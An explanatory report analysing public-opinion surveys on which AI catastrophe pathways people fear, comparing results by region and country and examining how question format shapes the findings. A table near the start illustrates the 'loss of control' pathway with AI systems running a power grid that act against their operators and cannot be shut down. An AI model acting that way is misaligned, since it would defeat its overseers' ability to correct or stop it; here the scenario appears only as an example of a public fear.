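# How imagined AI catastrophes differ by country, age, gender, education and politics

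## What does it mean to imagine a pathway to AI catastrophe, and how do surveys detect it?

People who think artificial intelligence (AI) could end in disaster imagine different disasters, such as the end of paid work or a machine that nobody can switch off. Pollsters and academics have tried to record such expectations for more than a decade, mostly in North America and Europe. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies dating from 2014 to 2023. They name job loss as one of the most prominent perceived risks, and they warn that results depend heavily on how pollsters frame the question, whom they ask and when.

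### Pathways and outcomes

A pathway is the chain of events by which a person expects AI to lead to disaster. For example, someone might expect companies to replace their staff, then wages to disappear, then public order to fail. A catastrophe is severe harm to a whole society. Human extinction is the extreme case, but many people who fear a catastrophe have something less severe in mind. Academic writers also use the term existential risk, which *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) explains as a threat of either premature extinction or permanent, drastic damage to what intelligent life from Earth could have become. A dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would probably meet that definition, even if it killed no one.

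Six pathways recur in the surveys, and all of them appear in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. For that study, Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, interviewed 80,508 Claude users in December 2025 about their hopes and fears. The examples in the table are illustrative, and the percentages are the shares of interviewees who raised the concern closest to each pathway.

| Pathway | What someone might expect | Nearest concern in Anthropic's interviews |
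|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Firms replace so many workers that most households lose their income and public order fails. | Jobs and economy, 22.3% |
| Surveillance | A government runs camera, phone and bank records through AI and punishes anyone who looks disloyal. | Surveillance and privacy, 13.1% |
| Misuse | A terrorist group makes and releases a deadly virus with a chatbot's help. | Malicious use, 13.0% |
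| Loss of control | AI systems that run the power grid act against their operators' wishes, and engineers cannot shut them down. | Existential risk, 6.7% |
| Cognitive dependency | People leave so much reading and judging to AI that hardly anyone can manage without it. | Cognitive atrophy, 16.3% |
| Collapse of shared truth | Faked video and text become so common that voters and courts cannot agree on what happened. | Misinformation, 13.6% |

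The percentages count everyone who raised a concern at all, however mild. One interviewee in South Korea regretted getting excellent grades by memorising AI's answers. Anthropic classified this as cognitive atrophy, but it is a personal regret rather than a catastrophe for society. An American software engineer described both a cause and an outcome of catastrophe: "If you build superintelligence without solving alignment, then nobody gets to grow up." (Alignment is the work of making an AI system's aims match human ones.)

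Detecting a pathway to catastrophe requires knowing both how a person thinks the harm would come about and how large it would be. Most polls establish only one of these. Lists of concerns identify the cause but not the scale, while polls about extinction identify only the scale. Anthropic's "existential risk" category makes cause and scale harder to separate because it includes both AI that nobody can control and extinction by any route.

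### An early classification

Some years before ChatGPT, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked 1,078 people in Britain about eight short statements on the future of AI for their paper *Scary Robots*. They drew respondents from an online panel that the research firm GfK managed for the BBC, and weighted the answers to match the population. The statements came from an earlier study in which Cave and Dihal examined English-language Western stories about intelligent machines. They found four hopes in those stories, each of which could turn into a fear. The hope for an easy life, for instance, could become the fear of being put out of work.

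| Fear | Content of the statement | Had heard it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence | We rely too much on machines, which replace people in jobs, relationships and socialising | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Uprising | Computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Alienation | We come to prefer AI's company to that of humans | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Inhumanity | Enhanced bodies make us more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

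Respondents answered on ten-point scales, and the last two columns show how many chose one of the three scores at the relevant end. Alienation worried as many people as obsolescence did, but only about half as many thought alienation was likely as thought obsolescence was, so people's worry about an outcome is a poor guide to how likely they think it is.

The scheme is an incomplete list of present-day fears. It has no statement about surveillance, crime or faked news. It lists weapons among the hopes, as a source of military strength, although twice as many respondents felt concerned about them (34%) as excited (17%). The obsolescence statement combines job loss with over-reliance and the loss of human company, an overlap that Cave and colleagues acknowledge, so we can't tell how much of the 51% reflects concern about jobs. The uprising statement comes closest to loss of control, but it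 doesn't specify what the more powerful computers would do.

Before they saw any of this, respondents had described AI in their own words, as if to a friend. About a quarter of the 622 who answered mentioned robots, and 7.7% expressed anxiety without being asked about it. Thirty-six answers consisted of little more than "scary" or "creepy", with no pathway to catastrophe. Some of the people whom pollsters count as worried about AI probably have no pathway in mind either, and if a pollster then gives them a list of dangers, the ones they tick will make it look as if they do.

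### Three ways of asking

Researchers can ask an open-ended question, which people answer in their own words. They can give people a prompted list of dangers to choose from or rate. Or they can describe a single outcome and ask whether people agree with it, worry about it or think it likely.

*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) used the open-ended method with 330 Americans. They mentioned lost jobs 144 times, irresponsible use by countries or businesses 66 times, misinformation 55 times and uncontrollable AI 49 times. Over-reliance (20) and loss of privacy (17) came up much less often. Because respondents are not given answers to choose from, this method can reveal dangers that the researchers had not thought of. But the counts depend on how the researchers group the answers. They counted over-reliance separately from a decline in inventive thinking, which had 42 mentions. Combining the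 two, as the idea of cognitive dependency would suggest, gives 62 mentions and moves dependency from eighth place to third.

It is also hard to tell what it means when a respondent doesn't mention something. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll after the 2008 US presidential election that asked people which issue had mattered most to their vote. When interviewers read a list of issues that included the economy, 58% chose it, but only 35% named it when asked without a list. People who heard the list were also less likely to name an issue that wasn't on it: 8% did so, compared with 43% of those who answered freely.

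Britons chose AI as a likely cause of human extinction more often from a list than they named it unprompted. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to wipe out humanity within a century, and estimated that 9% of the public would mention AI. In 2023 the polling company YouGov let Britons pick up to three causes from a list, and about 17% picked robots or AI. Climate change was chosen less often from the list (38%) than it was written down (58%). Elsey and Moss point out that nearly all their respondents gave three answers, while YouGov's seem to have averaged about two. That should have lowered every figure in the YouGov poll, so it doesn't explain why AI's was higher. Perhaps people don't think of extinction by AI until they see it listed, or perhaps they have thought of it but feel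 silly writing it down. Elsey and Moss call both explanations speculative.

A prompted list makes groups easier to compare because everyone considers the same dangers. Clearer Thinking, for example, had participants rate each of 16 concerns about AI from "not at all" to "extremely" concerned. But a list cannot measure concern about a danger that is not on it. If the number of choices is capped, whether people choose one danger also depends on how much they worry about the others. When YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) let Americans choose up to three causes of extinction, 55% chose nuclear war and 16% chose robots or AI. With such a cap, a group that cares little about climate change may choose AI more often than other groups do, even if it fears AI no more than they do.

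Surveys find the most concern when they ask about a single scenario. In April 2023, YouGov found 46% of Americans at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. In the same month, Rethink Priorities, the research group where Elsey and Moss work, estimated that just 4% considered AI the single most likely cause of extinction. Both figures can be right, because a person can worry about AI and still think nuclear war is more likely to cause extinction. In YouGov's poll, AI ranked fifth of nine causes. By September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of Americans concerned about a potential threat to human survival, but its question was worded differently from YouGov's, so the two polls can't be read as a trend.

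YouGov asked its question twice that April. Critics objected that the first version followed questions about machines overtaking human intelligence and about a proposed pause in AI development. YouGov moved or dropped those questions for the second version, and the result stayed at 46%. However, only 43% were concerned about the end of the human race from any cause, fewer than were concerned about AI causing it. Logically, the general worry should be at least as common. YouGov attributes the difference to people being more likely to say they are concerned when a question names a cause.

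The word "concerned" is ambiguous. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* noted that the question mixes how likely the outcome seems with how bad it would be. People can also believe in a danger without giving it much weight. Jain (2026) found in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of 3,008 registered US voters polled thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, while 6% put AI among their top two issues.

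Asking people whether they agree with a statement can distort comparisons between groups. Less educated respondents are more inclined to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them, according to Pew Research Center, so a gap by education may have nothing to do with AI. Disagreement can also be hard to interpret. When Rethink Priorities tested the claim that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that the most common reason, mentioned by 36% of those who disagreed, was that other problems mattered more, which someone can believe while still expecting an AI catastrophe.

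### Naming AI is not naming a pathway

The extinction figures above don't show how respondents think AI would cause extinction. Elsey and Moss's category included any mention of robots, AI or artificial intelligence, and YouGov's list had a single option for "Robots / artificial intelligence". A respondent who chose that option might be picturing rebellious machines, a dictator's drones, or a nuclear war started by a faulty warning system.

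Some fear of AI may also be counted under other categories. Elsey and Moss had separate categories for nuclear weapons, terrorism and man-made pandemics. A respondent who expects terrorists to design a virus with AI could reasonably have written "bioweapons", and would then be missing from the 9%. Polls of this type probably detect fear of losing control of AI better than fear of its misuse, though without follow-up questions this is a guess. They give no reason to assume that everyone who picks AI expects it to escape human control.

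### Level and mix

Two groups can differ in their level of concern (how worried they are overall) or their mix of concerns (which dangers they single out). The figures below are invented and show the percentage of each group that is very worried about each danger.

| Invented group | Job loss | Surveillance | Loss of control | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| B | 30 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
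| C | 50 | 35 | 20 | 35 |
| D | 20 | 35 | 50 | 35 |

Group A is twice as worried as group B, but both groups rank the dangers in the same order. Loss of control makes up a sixth of the total worry in each (20 of 120 points in A, 10 of 60 in B). A reporter who saw only the loss-of-control scores could truthfully write that A fears runaway AI twice as much as B does, but this would mislead readers into thinking that A is especially afraid of it. Groups C and D are equally worried on average, but they imagine different disasters, with loss of control accounting for 19% of the worry in C and 48% in D. These shares are a finer test than the rankings, because they can change considerably before any two dangers swap places.

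The question format determines whether a survey can detect differences in how worried people are, in which dangers worry them, or in both. A question about a single scenario measures the level of worry about that danger but not the mix of dangers that worry people. Letting respondents pick a limited number of dangers from a list mostly measures the mix, since a calm respondent and a terrified one can both pick three. Asking them to rate every danger on the list measures both. Open-ended answers also show the mix, but talkative people raise more concerns than terse ones (Anthropic's interviewees averaged 2.3 each), so a talkative group can look more worried about everything.

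Real groups sometimes resemble A and B. In a separate survey of Americans, Anthropic found that opinions on most questions differed little by party, region or education, and that where people disagreed, they differed mostly in how strongly they felt.

### Present harms and future catastrophe

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides a baseline for all the group comparisons. It tested a common complaint that talk of AI wiping out humanity draws attention away from the damage AI already does. The researchers ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. They recruited participants from Prolific, an opt-in panel of volunteers who take online surveys, and balanced the samples for gender and ideology. An opt-in panel is a weaker basis for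 national percentages than a probability sample, in which researchers draw people at random with known chances, but this matters less for an experiment that compares randomly assigned groups.

Participants in three treatment groups each read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read about existential threats, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

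People rated immediate harms well above existential ones on capability and likelihood, even if they had just read the existential headlines. They rated the two about equally on impact, so they did not think extinction would matter less if it came. Hoes and Gilardi describe this as greater concern about present harms, which is a fair reading, but the ratings show more specifically that people found present harms more believable.

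The existential headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Belief in immediate harms did not fall, and in the first experiment it rose slightly. In the second experiment, readers of existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, the closest any result came to a distraction effect. That difference narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment.

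So reading about one danger does not seem to displace concern about another, at least in the minutes after reading five headlines. Whether existential warnings divert money or regulators' attention is a separate question, which the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats as open. The experiments are more than two years old, but a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll suggests a related ordering, with Americans concerned about human survival but much more worried about people using AI to harm others.

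The six pathways don't divide neatly into immediate and existential risks, because people can imagine the same pathway at different scales. Hoes and Gilardi count job losses among the immediate harms, which fits someone who expects a few redundancies at the office. But someone who expects most work to disappear, and social order with it, is imagining a catastrophe.

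## How do the main fears differ between world regions?

The largest open-ended comparison of world regions comes from Anthropic's interviews with 80,508 Claude users, published in March 2026. Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to take part over one week in December 2025, and participants came from 159 countries and used 70 languages.

One participant posted a full transcript online as *anthropic research subject #80,508*. It opens with a notice that the interviewer is an AI from Anthropic and that the conversation will take 10 to 15 minutes. Claude asked everyone the same core questions and improvised the follow-ups. It first asked about hopes ("If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?") and later asked whether AI could develop in a way that went against the person's vision or values. Anthropic then used Claude to sort the answers by concern, and one person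 could have several concerns.

| Concern | What Anthropic counted under it | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | Invented facts, false citations, time lost to checking | 26.7% |
| Jobs and economy | Unemployment, stagnant wages, inequality | 22.3% |
| Autonomy and agency | AI deciding without oversight, people growing passive, forced adoption | 21.9% |
| Cognitive atrophy | Lost skills, intellectual passivity, weaker critical thinking | 16.3% |
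| Governance | Missing laws, unclear liability, weak democratic oversight | 14.7% |
| Misinformation | Deepfakes, propaganda, loss of a shared reality | 13.6% |
| Surveillance and privacy | Mass surveillance, data exploitation, authoritarian control | 13.1% |
| Malicious use (misuse) | Scams, hacking, weapons, including biological ones | 13.0% |
| Meaning and creativity | AI taking over creative work or a person's purpose in life | 11.7% |
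| Over-restriction | Safety rules that block legitimate uses | 11.7% |
| Well-being and dependency | Loneliness, compulsive use, preferring AI companions to people | 11.2% |
| Sycophancy | AI that agrees too readily and feeds delusions | 10.8% |
| Existential risk | Uncontrollable or misaligned AI, extinction | 6.7% |

Several of these are complaints about a product. Someone worried about over-restriction wants AI to have fewer limits, which is nearly the opposite of fearing that nobody can stop it. The autonomy category covers both AI that makes decisions without oversight and people who stop deciding for themselves, so some interviewees who fear losing control of AI probably appear there instead of under existential risk.

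Anthropic also counted how many people had seen a harm for themselves. Unreliability came up somewhere in 37% of the interviews; 29% of interviewees had run into it and 8% only expected it. Economic displacement was mostly something people imagined, at least in late 2025, since 4% had seen it and 14% expected it.

### Who the interviewees were

Anthropic rated 67% of its interviews as positive about AI overall, but notes that its interviewees had found enough value in AI to keep using it. The day after publication, it corrected a sentence that said 67% of "people" view AI positively, changing it to refer to interviewees. The public is gloomier. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, which covers 25 countries, reports that more people are concerned than excited about AI's use.

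Claude users' mix of concerns may also be unusual. The 330 Americans in *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* resembled the US population in age, sex, ethnicity and political views. Up to 44% of them mentioned lost jobs, while 24.6% of Anthropic's North American interviewees raised jobs or the economy. Up to 15% mentioned uncontrollable AI. Unreliability, the most common concern among Claude users, wasn't among the study's themes. Privacy came up less often among the 330 Americans (about 5%) than among Anthropic's interviewees, so Claude users don't worry less than other people about every social issue. The two studies also asked different questions, so it's unclear how much of the difference in results is due to who took part.

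Anthropic acknowledges that asking about hopes first probably lowered the number of fears people mentioned, since some may have made less effort by the time they reached the question about fears. The company also has a commercial interest in the answers, and it built the interviewer, wrote the questions and ran the analysis. Interviewees knew they were describing AI's faults to an AI company's product, and some may have held back.

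All of this matters less for comparing regions if it affects them equally, but it may not. A Claude user in California is a fairly ordinary office worker, while one in Kampala may be much keener on new technology than most people nearby.

### Surveillance in Western Europe, mental decline in East Asia

Unreliability, jobs and autonomy were the leading concerns in almost every region. Regions differed mostly in the less common concerns. In Western Europe, 17% of interviewees raised surveillance and privacy, about 1.3 times the 13.1% share among all interviewees. In East Asia, 7% did, about half the overall share.

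| Concern | Region | Share there | All interviewees | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance and privacy | Western Europe | 17% | 13.1% | 1.3 |
| Surveillance and privacy | East Asia | 7% | 13.1% | 0.5 |
| Governance | Oceania | 19% | 14.7% | 1.3 |
| Governance | North America | 18% | 14.7% | 1.2 |
| Governance | East Asia | 12% | 14.7% | 0.8 |
| Cognitive atrophy | East Asia | 18% | 16.3% | 1.1 |
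| Meaning and creativity | East Asia | 13% | 11.7% | 1.1 |

Western Europeans were about 2.4 times as likely as East Asians to mention surveillance. No other contrast in the table is nearly as large. Anthropic says that the West worries about who owns and controls AI, and East Asia about the personal implications of using it. The numbers support the claim about the West better than the one about East Asia. East Asians mentioned cognitive atrophy more often than interviewees in general, but the gap was less than two percentage points. With roughly 10,000 East Asian interviewees, that gap is unlikely to be chance, but it's small. East Asia stands out because people there mentioned surveillance and governance less often than people in any other region.

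Some of the regional difference in fears may reflect a difference in hopes, because Claude asked people what would go against the vision they had just described. Those visions varied by region, and East Asians were the most likely to want AI's help with personal transformation (19%, against 13.7% overall). Someone who has just talked about becoming a better or wiser person has an obvious reason to name mental decline as a fear. Anthropic found a similar link within individuals. People who valued AI's emotional support were three times as likely as others to fear depending on it.

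Concerns also vary within East Asia. *From Access to Realized Affordances* (2026) compares the words university students in China, Japan and Mongolia used to describe their concerns about generative AI. Japanese students focused more on learning and critical thinking, especially the possibility that handing over too much work would weaken independent reasoning. Chinese students used more words about accuracy, privacy and how well AI represents local knowledge. Mongolian students were more concerned with practical reliability, including incomplete answers in Mongolian. All three groups mentioned privacy and dependence to some extent, and none of these concerns amounts to a catastrophe. Only the Japanese emphasis resembles Anthropic's description of the whole region. Anthropic doesn't officially offer Claude in mainland China, so its East Asian interviewees probably lived mostly in Japan, South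 Korea and Taiwan.

### Do poorer regions worry less about jobs?

Anthropic gives the share of interviewees in each of 12 regions who brought up jobs or the economy. The last column is the share of interviews that Anthropic did not rate as positive about AI overall, including neutral ones.

| Region | Interviewees (approx.) | Raised jobs or economy | Not positive about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 23,000 | 24.6% | 34.5% |
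| Oceania | 2,000 | 24.3% | 35.5% |
| Western Europe | 15,000 | 22.5% | 35.6% |
| Southern and Eastern Europe | 9,000 | 22.1% | 34.0% |
| East Asia | 10,000 | 21.9% | 34.5% |
| South Asia | 5,000 | 21.5% | 30.8% |
| Middle East | 2,000 | 19.9% | 29.2% |
| Southeast Asia | 3,000 | 19.3% | 28.3% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 8,000 | 18.5% | 26.3% |
| North Africa | 1,000 | 18.2% | 30.6% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2,000 | 18.2% | 24.2% |
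| Central Asia | under 500 | 15.9% | 31.1% |

North Americans and Western Europeans gave nearly half of the interviews, so the figures for "all interviewees" reflect their views more than those of other regions. Giving every region equal weight would lower the overall share for fears about jobs from 22.3% to about 20.6%.

Anthropic reports that people in poorer regions raised jobs less often, but that their worries leaned more towards jobs and unreliability than towards issues such as governance, misinformation and existential risk. Both can be true because the first finding is about how many people had a worry, and the second is about which worries they had.

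In Sub-Saharan Africa, 18.2% of interviewees raised jobs as a concern about AI, compared with 24.6% in North America. But 18% of interviewees in Sub-Saharan Africa had no concerns about AI, compared with 8% in North America. Leaving those people out raises the share who mentioned jobs to 22.2% in Sub-Saharan Africa and 26.7% in North America, which narrows the gap from 6.4 points to 4.5.

Jobs' share of all concerns also depends on how many concerns each person raised. Suppose, with invented averages, that 100 North Americans raised 250 concerns and 100 Africans raised 170. Jobs would then make up 9.8% of the North American concerns and 10.7% of the African ones, even though fewer Africans had mentioned jobs. The African share is higher whenever Africans raise fewer than about 74% as many concerns per person as North Americans do. Either way, jobs can rank near the top of a region's short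 list of concerns even when fewer people there have any concerns.

Saffron Huang, who led the study, said richer and poorer countries "just divide so cleanly," according to IEEE ComSoc's *Anthropic Claude Users Reveal AI Hallucinations as their Top Concern*. The split is fairly clean for overall sentiment but less so for jobs, which South Asians raised almost as often as East Asians did. Anthropic calls concern about jobs the strongest predictor of a person's overall sentiment. But Claude rated that sentiment from the same transcript in which the person talked about jobs, and someone who spends several minutes on unemployment will sound more negative for that reason alone.

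Different regions appear calm when a survey asks directly about AI's dangers. For *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026), the polling firm GlobeScan asked members of Gen Z, now in their teens and twenties, how serious those dangers are. The share answering "very serious" was 40% in both the United States and India, 39% in Indonesia and South Africa, 24% in Germany, 18% in France, 13% in China and 12% in Japan.

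That seems inconsistent with the idea that people in poorer countries simply worry less. South Asian and African Claude users were about twice as likely as North American ones to name no concern, but when GlobeScan asked directly about danger, young Indians and South Africans answered almost exactly as young Americans did. South Asian and African users may have worries they don't volunteer to a chatbot, or they may differ from other people in their countries. People in different countries may also mean different things by a phrase like "very serious". Anthropic suggests that keen early adopters and AI's smaller presence in local workplaces could explain some of the optimism it recorded.

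### The same question in 2019

A version of this regional pattern predates ChatGPT. For *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021) worked with the research firm Ipsos to survey 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019. They asked people to describe in their own words the feelings that came to mind when they heard the phrase "artificial intelligence". Professional coders read the answers in the original languages and tagged them with 92 codes, 44 of which the researchers then sorted into four groups. An answer could fall into more than one group, and about a third of respondents gave answers that fell into none.

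| Country | Exciting | Useful | Worrying | Futuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 14% | 9% | 33% | 21% |
| Australia | 17% | 9% | 31% | 22% |
| France | 10% | 11% | 31% | 20% |
| United States | 15% | 7% | 30% | 19% |
| Brazil | 23% | 14% | 21% | 34% |
| South Korea | 6% | 19% | 14% | 38% |
| Nigeria | 25% | 11% | 11% | 19% |
| India | 36% | 18% | 9% | 24% |

The worrying group included fears about jobs, privacy and machines taking over, as well as vaguer reactions such as "creepy". Kelley and colleagues quote individual answers as examples but do not count each fear by country. A Canadian worried about AI becoming smart enough to control people, an Australian about "future robot overlords", and a Brazilian about an AI that grows too autonomous and turns on its makers. People in at least seven of the eight countries, including the United States and Nigeria, wrote about lost work. On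 privacy, an American suspected a phone of listening in, and a Nigerian had heard of an app that undresses people in photographs.

Loss of control is probably more common in these answers than the "worrying" column shows, because the coders put mentions of Skynet and *The Terminator*, in which machines try to exterminate humanity, in the "futuristic" group along with neutral remarks about robots. This could affect the results for Brazil and South Korea, where the futuristic group was largest, though many South Koreans were writing about home automation.

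How worried South Koreans appear depends on the question. They volunteered less than half as much worry as Americans did. But when Kelley and colleagues asked what AI would do over the next ten years, 61% of South Koreans expected weaker personal relationships, more than in any other country (the others ranged from 34% to 50%). Only 23% thought AI would be mostly good for society in the long term, about the same as in the United States (21%), while 60% said it could be either good or bad, depending on what happens. The concern about relationships fits Anthropic's later finding that East Asians focus on AI's effects on the person, although one country can't represent a region.

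People in the more enthusiastic countries also expressed worries when asked directly. Only 11% of Nigerians gave a worrying answer in their own words, but at least half of respondents in Nigeria and every other country except India (31%) expected AI to leave people with less privacy. On jobs, 53% of all respondents expected losses and 22% expected gains, with at least 39% expecting losses in every country.

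Kelley and colleagues found more optimism in the less developed countries, as Anthropic would six years later. The share who thought AI would be mostly good for society was 51% in India, 38% in Brazil and 37% in Nigeria, compared with 18% to 23% in the other five countries. But the two studies share a flaw, so their agreement provides less confirmation than it seems to. Kelley and colleagues used online panels, which overrepresent city dwellers in countries where internet access is limited. Their Indian sample was 70% male with an average age of 30, while the Canadian one was 47% male with an average age of 44. They also warn that Indian panelists are known for giving answers that please the researcher. Seven of the paper's eight authors worked at Google, so this study, like Anthropic's, involved an AI developer.

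### Global Dialogues and the end of work

The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that collects public views on AI, runs online surveys called Global Dialogues, in which participants answer questions and vote on one another's written answers. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. Of these participants, 55% expected AI to make good jobs scarcer and 28% expected it to make them easier to find. But 53% expected AI to improve community well-being, while 23% expected a decline.

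These figures help to separate ordinary worry about jobs from fear that job loss will lead to catastrophe. If the same people answered both questions, no more than 23 of the 55 percentage points could come from people who expected both fewer good jobs and a worse community. So most people who expect fewer good jobs don't appear to expect their communities to get worse.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports the eighth round of answers, from 1,041 people in 64 countries. Sixty per cent expected fewer good jobs within a decade, 40% expected their own job to be automated, and about six in ten knew someone who had already lost a job to automation. These shares are far higher than the 22.3% of Claude users who brought up jobs or the economy, partly because the survey respondents were answering direct questions about work.

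The regional results only partly match Anthropic's. Asked why society should share AI's wealth, 46% of participants said that AI is built on shared human knowledge, and 32% saw it as compensation for lost jobs. In the Middle East and North Africa, half chose compensation, which the Collective Intelligence Project attributes to anxiety about employment in a region with high youth unemployment. Anthropic's interviewees in both the Middle East and North Africa had raised jobs less often than average. The two results can both be true, since people can believe that AI's owners should compensate the unemployed without expecting to lose their own jobs. The two sources agree more closely on Sub-Saharan Africa, where 80% of participants thought AI's benefits were likely to reach their region, more than anywhere else.

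In the eighth round, some participants also feared that job loss could lead to catastrophe even if people still had an income. The Collective Intelligence Project asked people to imagine that AI does most tasks and to choose between a society of guaranteed jobs and one of guaranteed incomes. More people chose jobs (52%) than incomes (39%). Some who chose jobs wrote that people with an income and nothing to do would turn to drink, drugs or violence, and a few predicted the collapse of society. While 74% of participants in Western Asia agreed with a statement that guaranteed income could bring boredom, violence and a loss of meaning, only 10% of Buddhist participants did. In Indonesia, 75% agreed with a similar statement about laziness and corruption.

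These subgroup figures are based on few people. The round averaged about 16 participants per country, two-thirds of them under 35, and the Collective Intelligence Project did not aim for precise country-level results.

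## In which countries does job loss weigh most?

Indonesians and Singaporeans are the most likely to expect AI to destroy many jobs in their country, at 76% each. But the French are the most pessimistic when expectations that AI will create jobs are also taken into account. Both results come from Ipsos' *Predictions 2026 Report* (2025), a survey of 23,642 online adults under 75 in 30 countries, conducted in October and November 2025. Respondents judged how likely it was that "Artificial intelligence will lead to many new jobs being lost in my country", and judged the same statement with "created" in place of "lost". Most presumably took the awkward phrase "new jobs being lost" to mean further job losses.

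| Country | Many jobs lost: likely | Many jobs created: likely | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 73% | 30% | 43 |
| Great Britain | 69% | 30% | 39 |
| Belgium | 67% | 29% | 38 |
| Italy | 67% | 30% | 37 |
| Poland | 67% | 30% | 37 |
| Canada | 67% | 31% | 36 |
| Hungary | 59% | 23% | 36 |
| Sweden | 60% | 26% | 34 |
| Australia | 72% | 41% | 31 |
| Colombia | 73% | 42% | 31 |
| United States | 69% | 40% | 29 |
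| Chile | 66% | 38% | 28 |
| South Korea | 65% | 37% | 28 |
| Spain | 66% | 38% | 28 |
| Germany | 59% | 32% | 27 |
| Ireland | 69% | 42% | 27 |
| Netherlands | 63% | 36% | 27 |
| Romania | 66% | 39% | 27 |
| Peru | 70% | 47% | 23 |
| Mexico | 66% | 44% | 22 |
| Argentina | 61% | 40% | 21 |
| South Africa | 72% | 51% | 21 |
| Singapore | 76% | 60% | 16 |
| Brazil | 61% | 50% | 11 |
| Japan | 48% | 38% | 10 |
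| Türkiye | 73% | 64% | 9 |
| Indonesia | 76% | 68% | 8 |
| India | 62% | 57% | 5 |
| Malaysia | 72% | 67% | 5 |
| Thailand | 63% | 74% | -11 |
| 30-country average | 67% | 43% | 24 |

Countries differ much less on job losses than on job creation. In every country except Japan, between 59% and 76% of respondents expect job losses, while the share expecting new jobs ranges from 23% in Hungary to 74% in Thailand. Respondents could call both outcomes likely, and at least 44% of Indonesians did, because their two percentages add up to 144. They seem to expect upheaval in the job market more than a shortage of work. In France the two percentages add up to barely more than 100, so nearly all respondents could have chosen just one outcome.

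Japan's low figure is partly due to people who didn't take a side. Only 30% of Japanese respondents called heavy job losses unlikely, while 22% answered neither likely nor unlikely, compared with 8% on average. Among those who took a side, 62% expected many losses, which is still the lowest share but only three points below Hungary's.

Pew Research Center's survey of 37 countries, the newest international poll (Lippert, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, 2026), also found that people in high-income countries were more likely to expect fewer jobs than people in middle-income ones (Southern, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*, 2026). This matches the regional pattern in Anthropic's interviews. The United States was the third most pessimistic country, with 71% expecting fewer jobs (TechSpot, *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job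 market*, 2026). In the Ipsos poll it ranked only about tenth of 30 on losses and eleventh on the difference, so a single country's rank is less dependable than the broad divide between richer and poorer countries. Singapore and Japan are exceptions to that divide, as both are rich but near the bottom of the table.

### English-speaking countries and Western Europe

Rich countries also differ among themselves. In August 2025, YouGov polled four English-speaking countries (Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States) and five Western European ones (Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain). The most common answer in all nine was that AI would destroy more jobs than it created. The share of people who gave that answer ranged from 45% to 66%, with Britain and Australia both at the top. Only 6% to 14% expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed.

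YouGov also asked how AI had affected 17 areas of life so far, and scored each area by subtracting the share who saw a negative effect from the share who saw a positive one. Job security had the worst average score and varied most between countries. Britain scored -56, Italy +6 and Spain +10. These scores exaggerate differences, because a person who moves from negative to positive shifts the score twice, but Britons and Spaniards still gave very different answers.

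Yet two months later, Ipsos found almost no difference between the same countries, with 69% of Britons, 67% of Italians and 66% of Spaniards expecting many jobs to disappear. The two polls are compatible if Britons think the damage has already begun and Italians and Spaniards think it is still to come. France was in YouGov's less negative group, but a larger share of people there expected many jobs to disappear than in any of the four English-speaking countries. Across the eight countries that both firms polled, the English-speaking ones averaged 69% on Ipsos's question and the Western European ones 66%. The two groups therefore differ much more clearly in what people think AI has done to job security than in what they expect it to do to employment.

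### One's own job and everyone else's

People worry much less about their own jobs. In each of YouGov's nine countries, 16% to 27% of workers were worried about AI's effect on their current job, and 67% to 80% were not. The English-speaking countries did not stand out on this question, but more people there worried about their future careers (33% to 36%, compared with 21% to 28% in Western Europe).

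In its annual survey on AI, Ipsos has asked people how likely AI is to replace their current job in the next five years. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives the 2025 results. Across 30 countries, 11% of respondents said "very likely" and 26% "somewhat likely", while 56% thought it unlikely. The figures had hardly changed since 2024. In the 2026 edition of Ipsos' *AI Monitor*, more than a third of people at every income level were concerned that AI would replace their job within five years.

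Part of this gap can arise from accurate predictions. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone could correctly predict heavy national losses while nine workers in ten correctly predicted that they would keep their own jobs. People may still be underestimating the risk to themselves, but comparing the two percentages cannot show whether they are.

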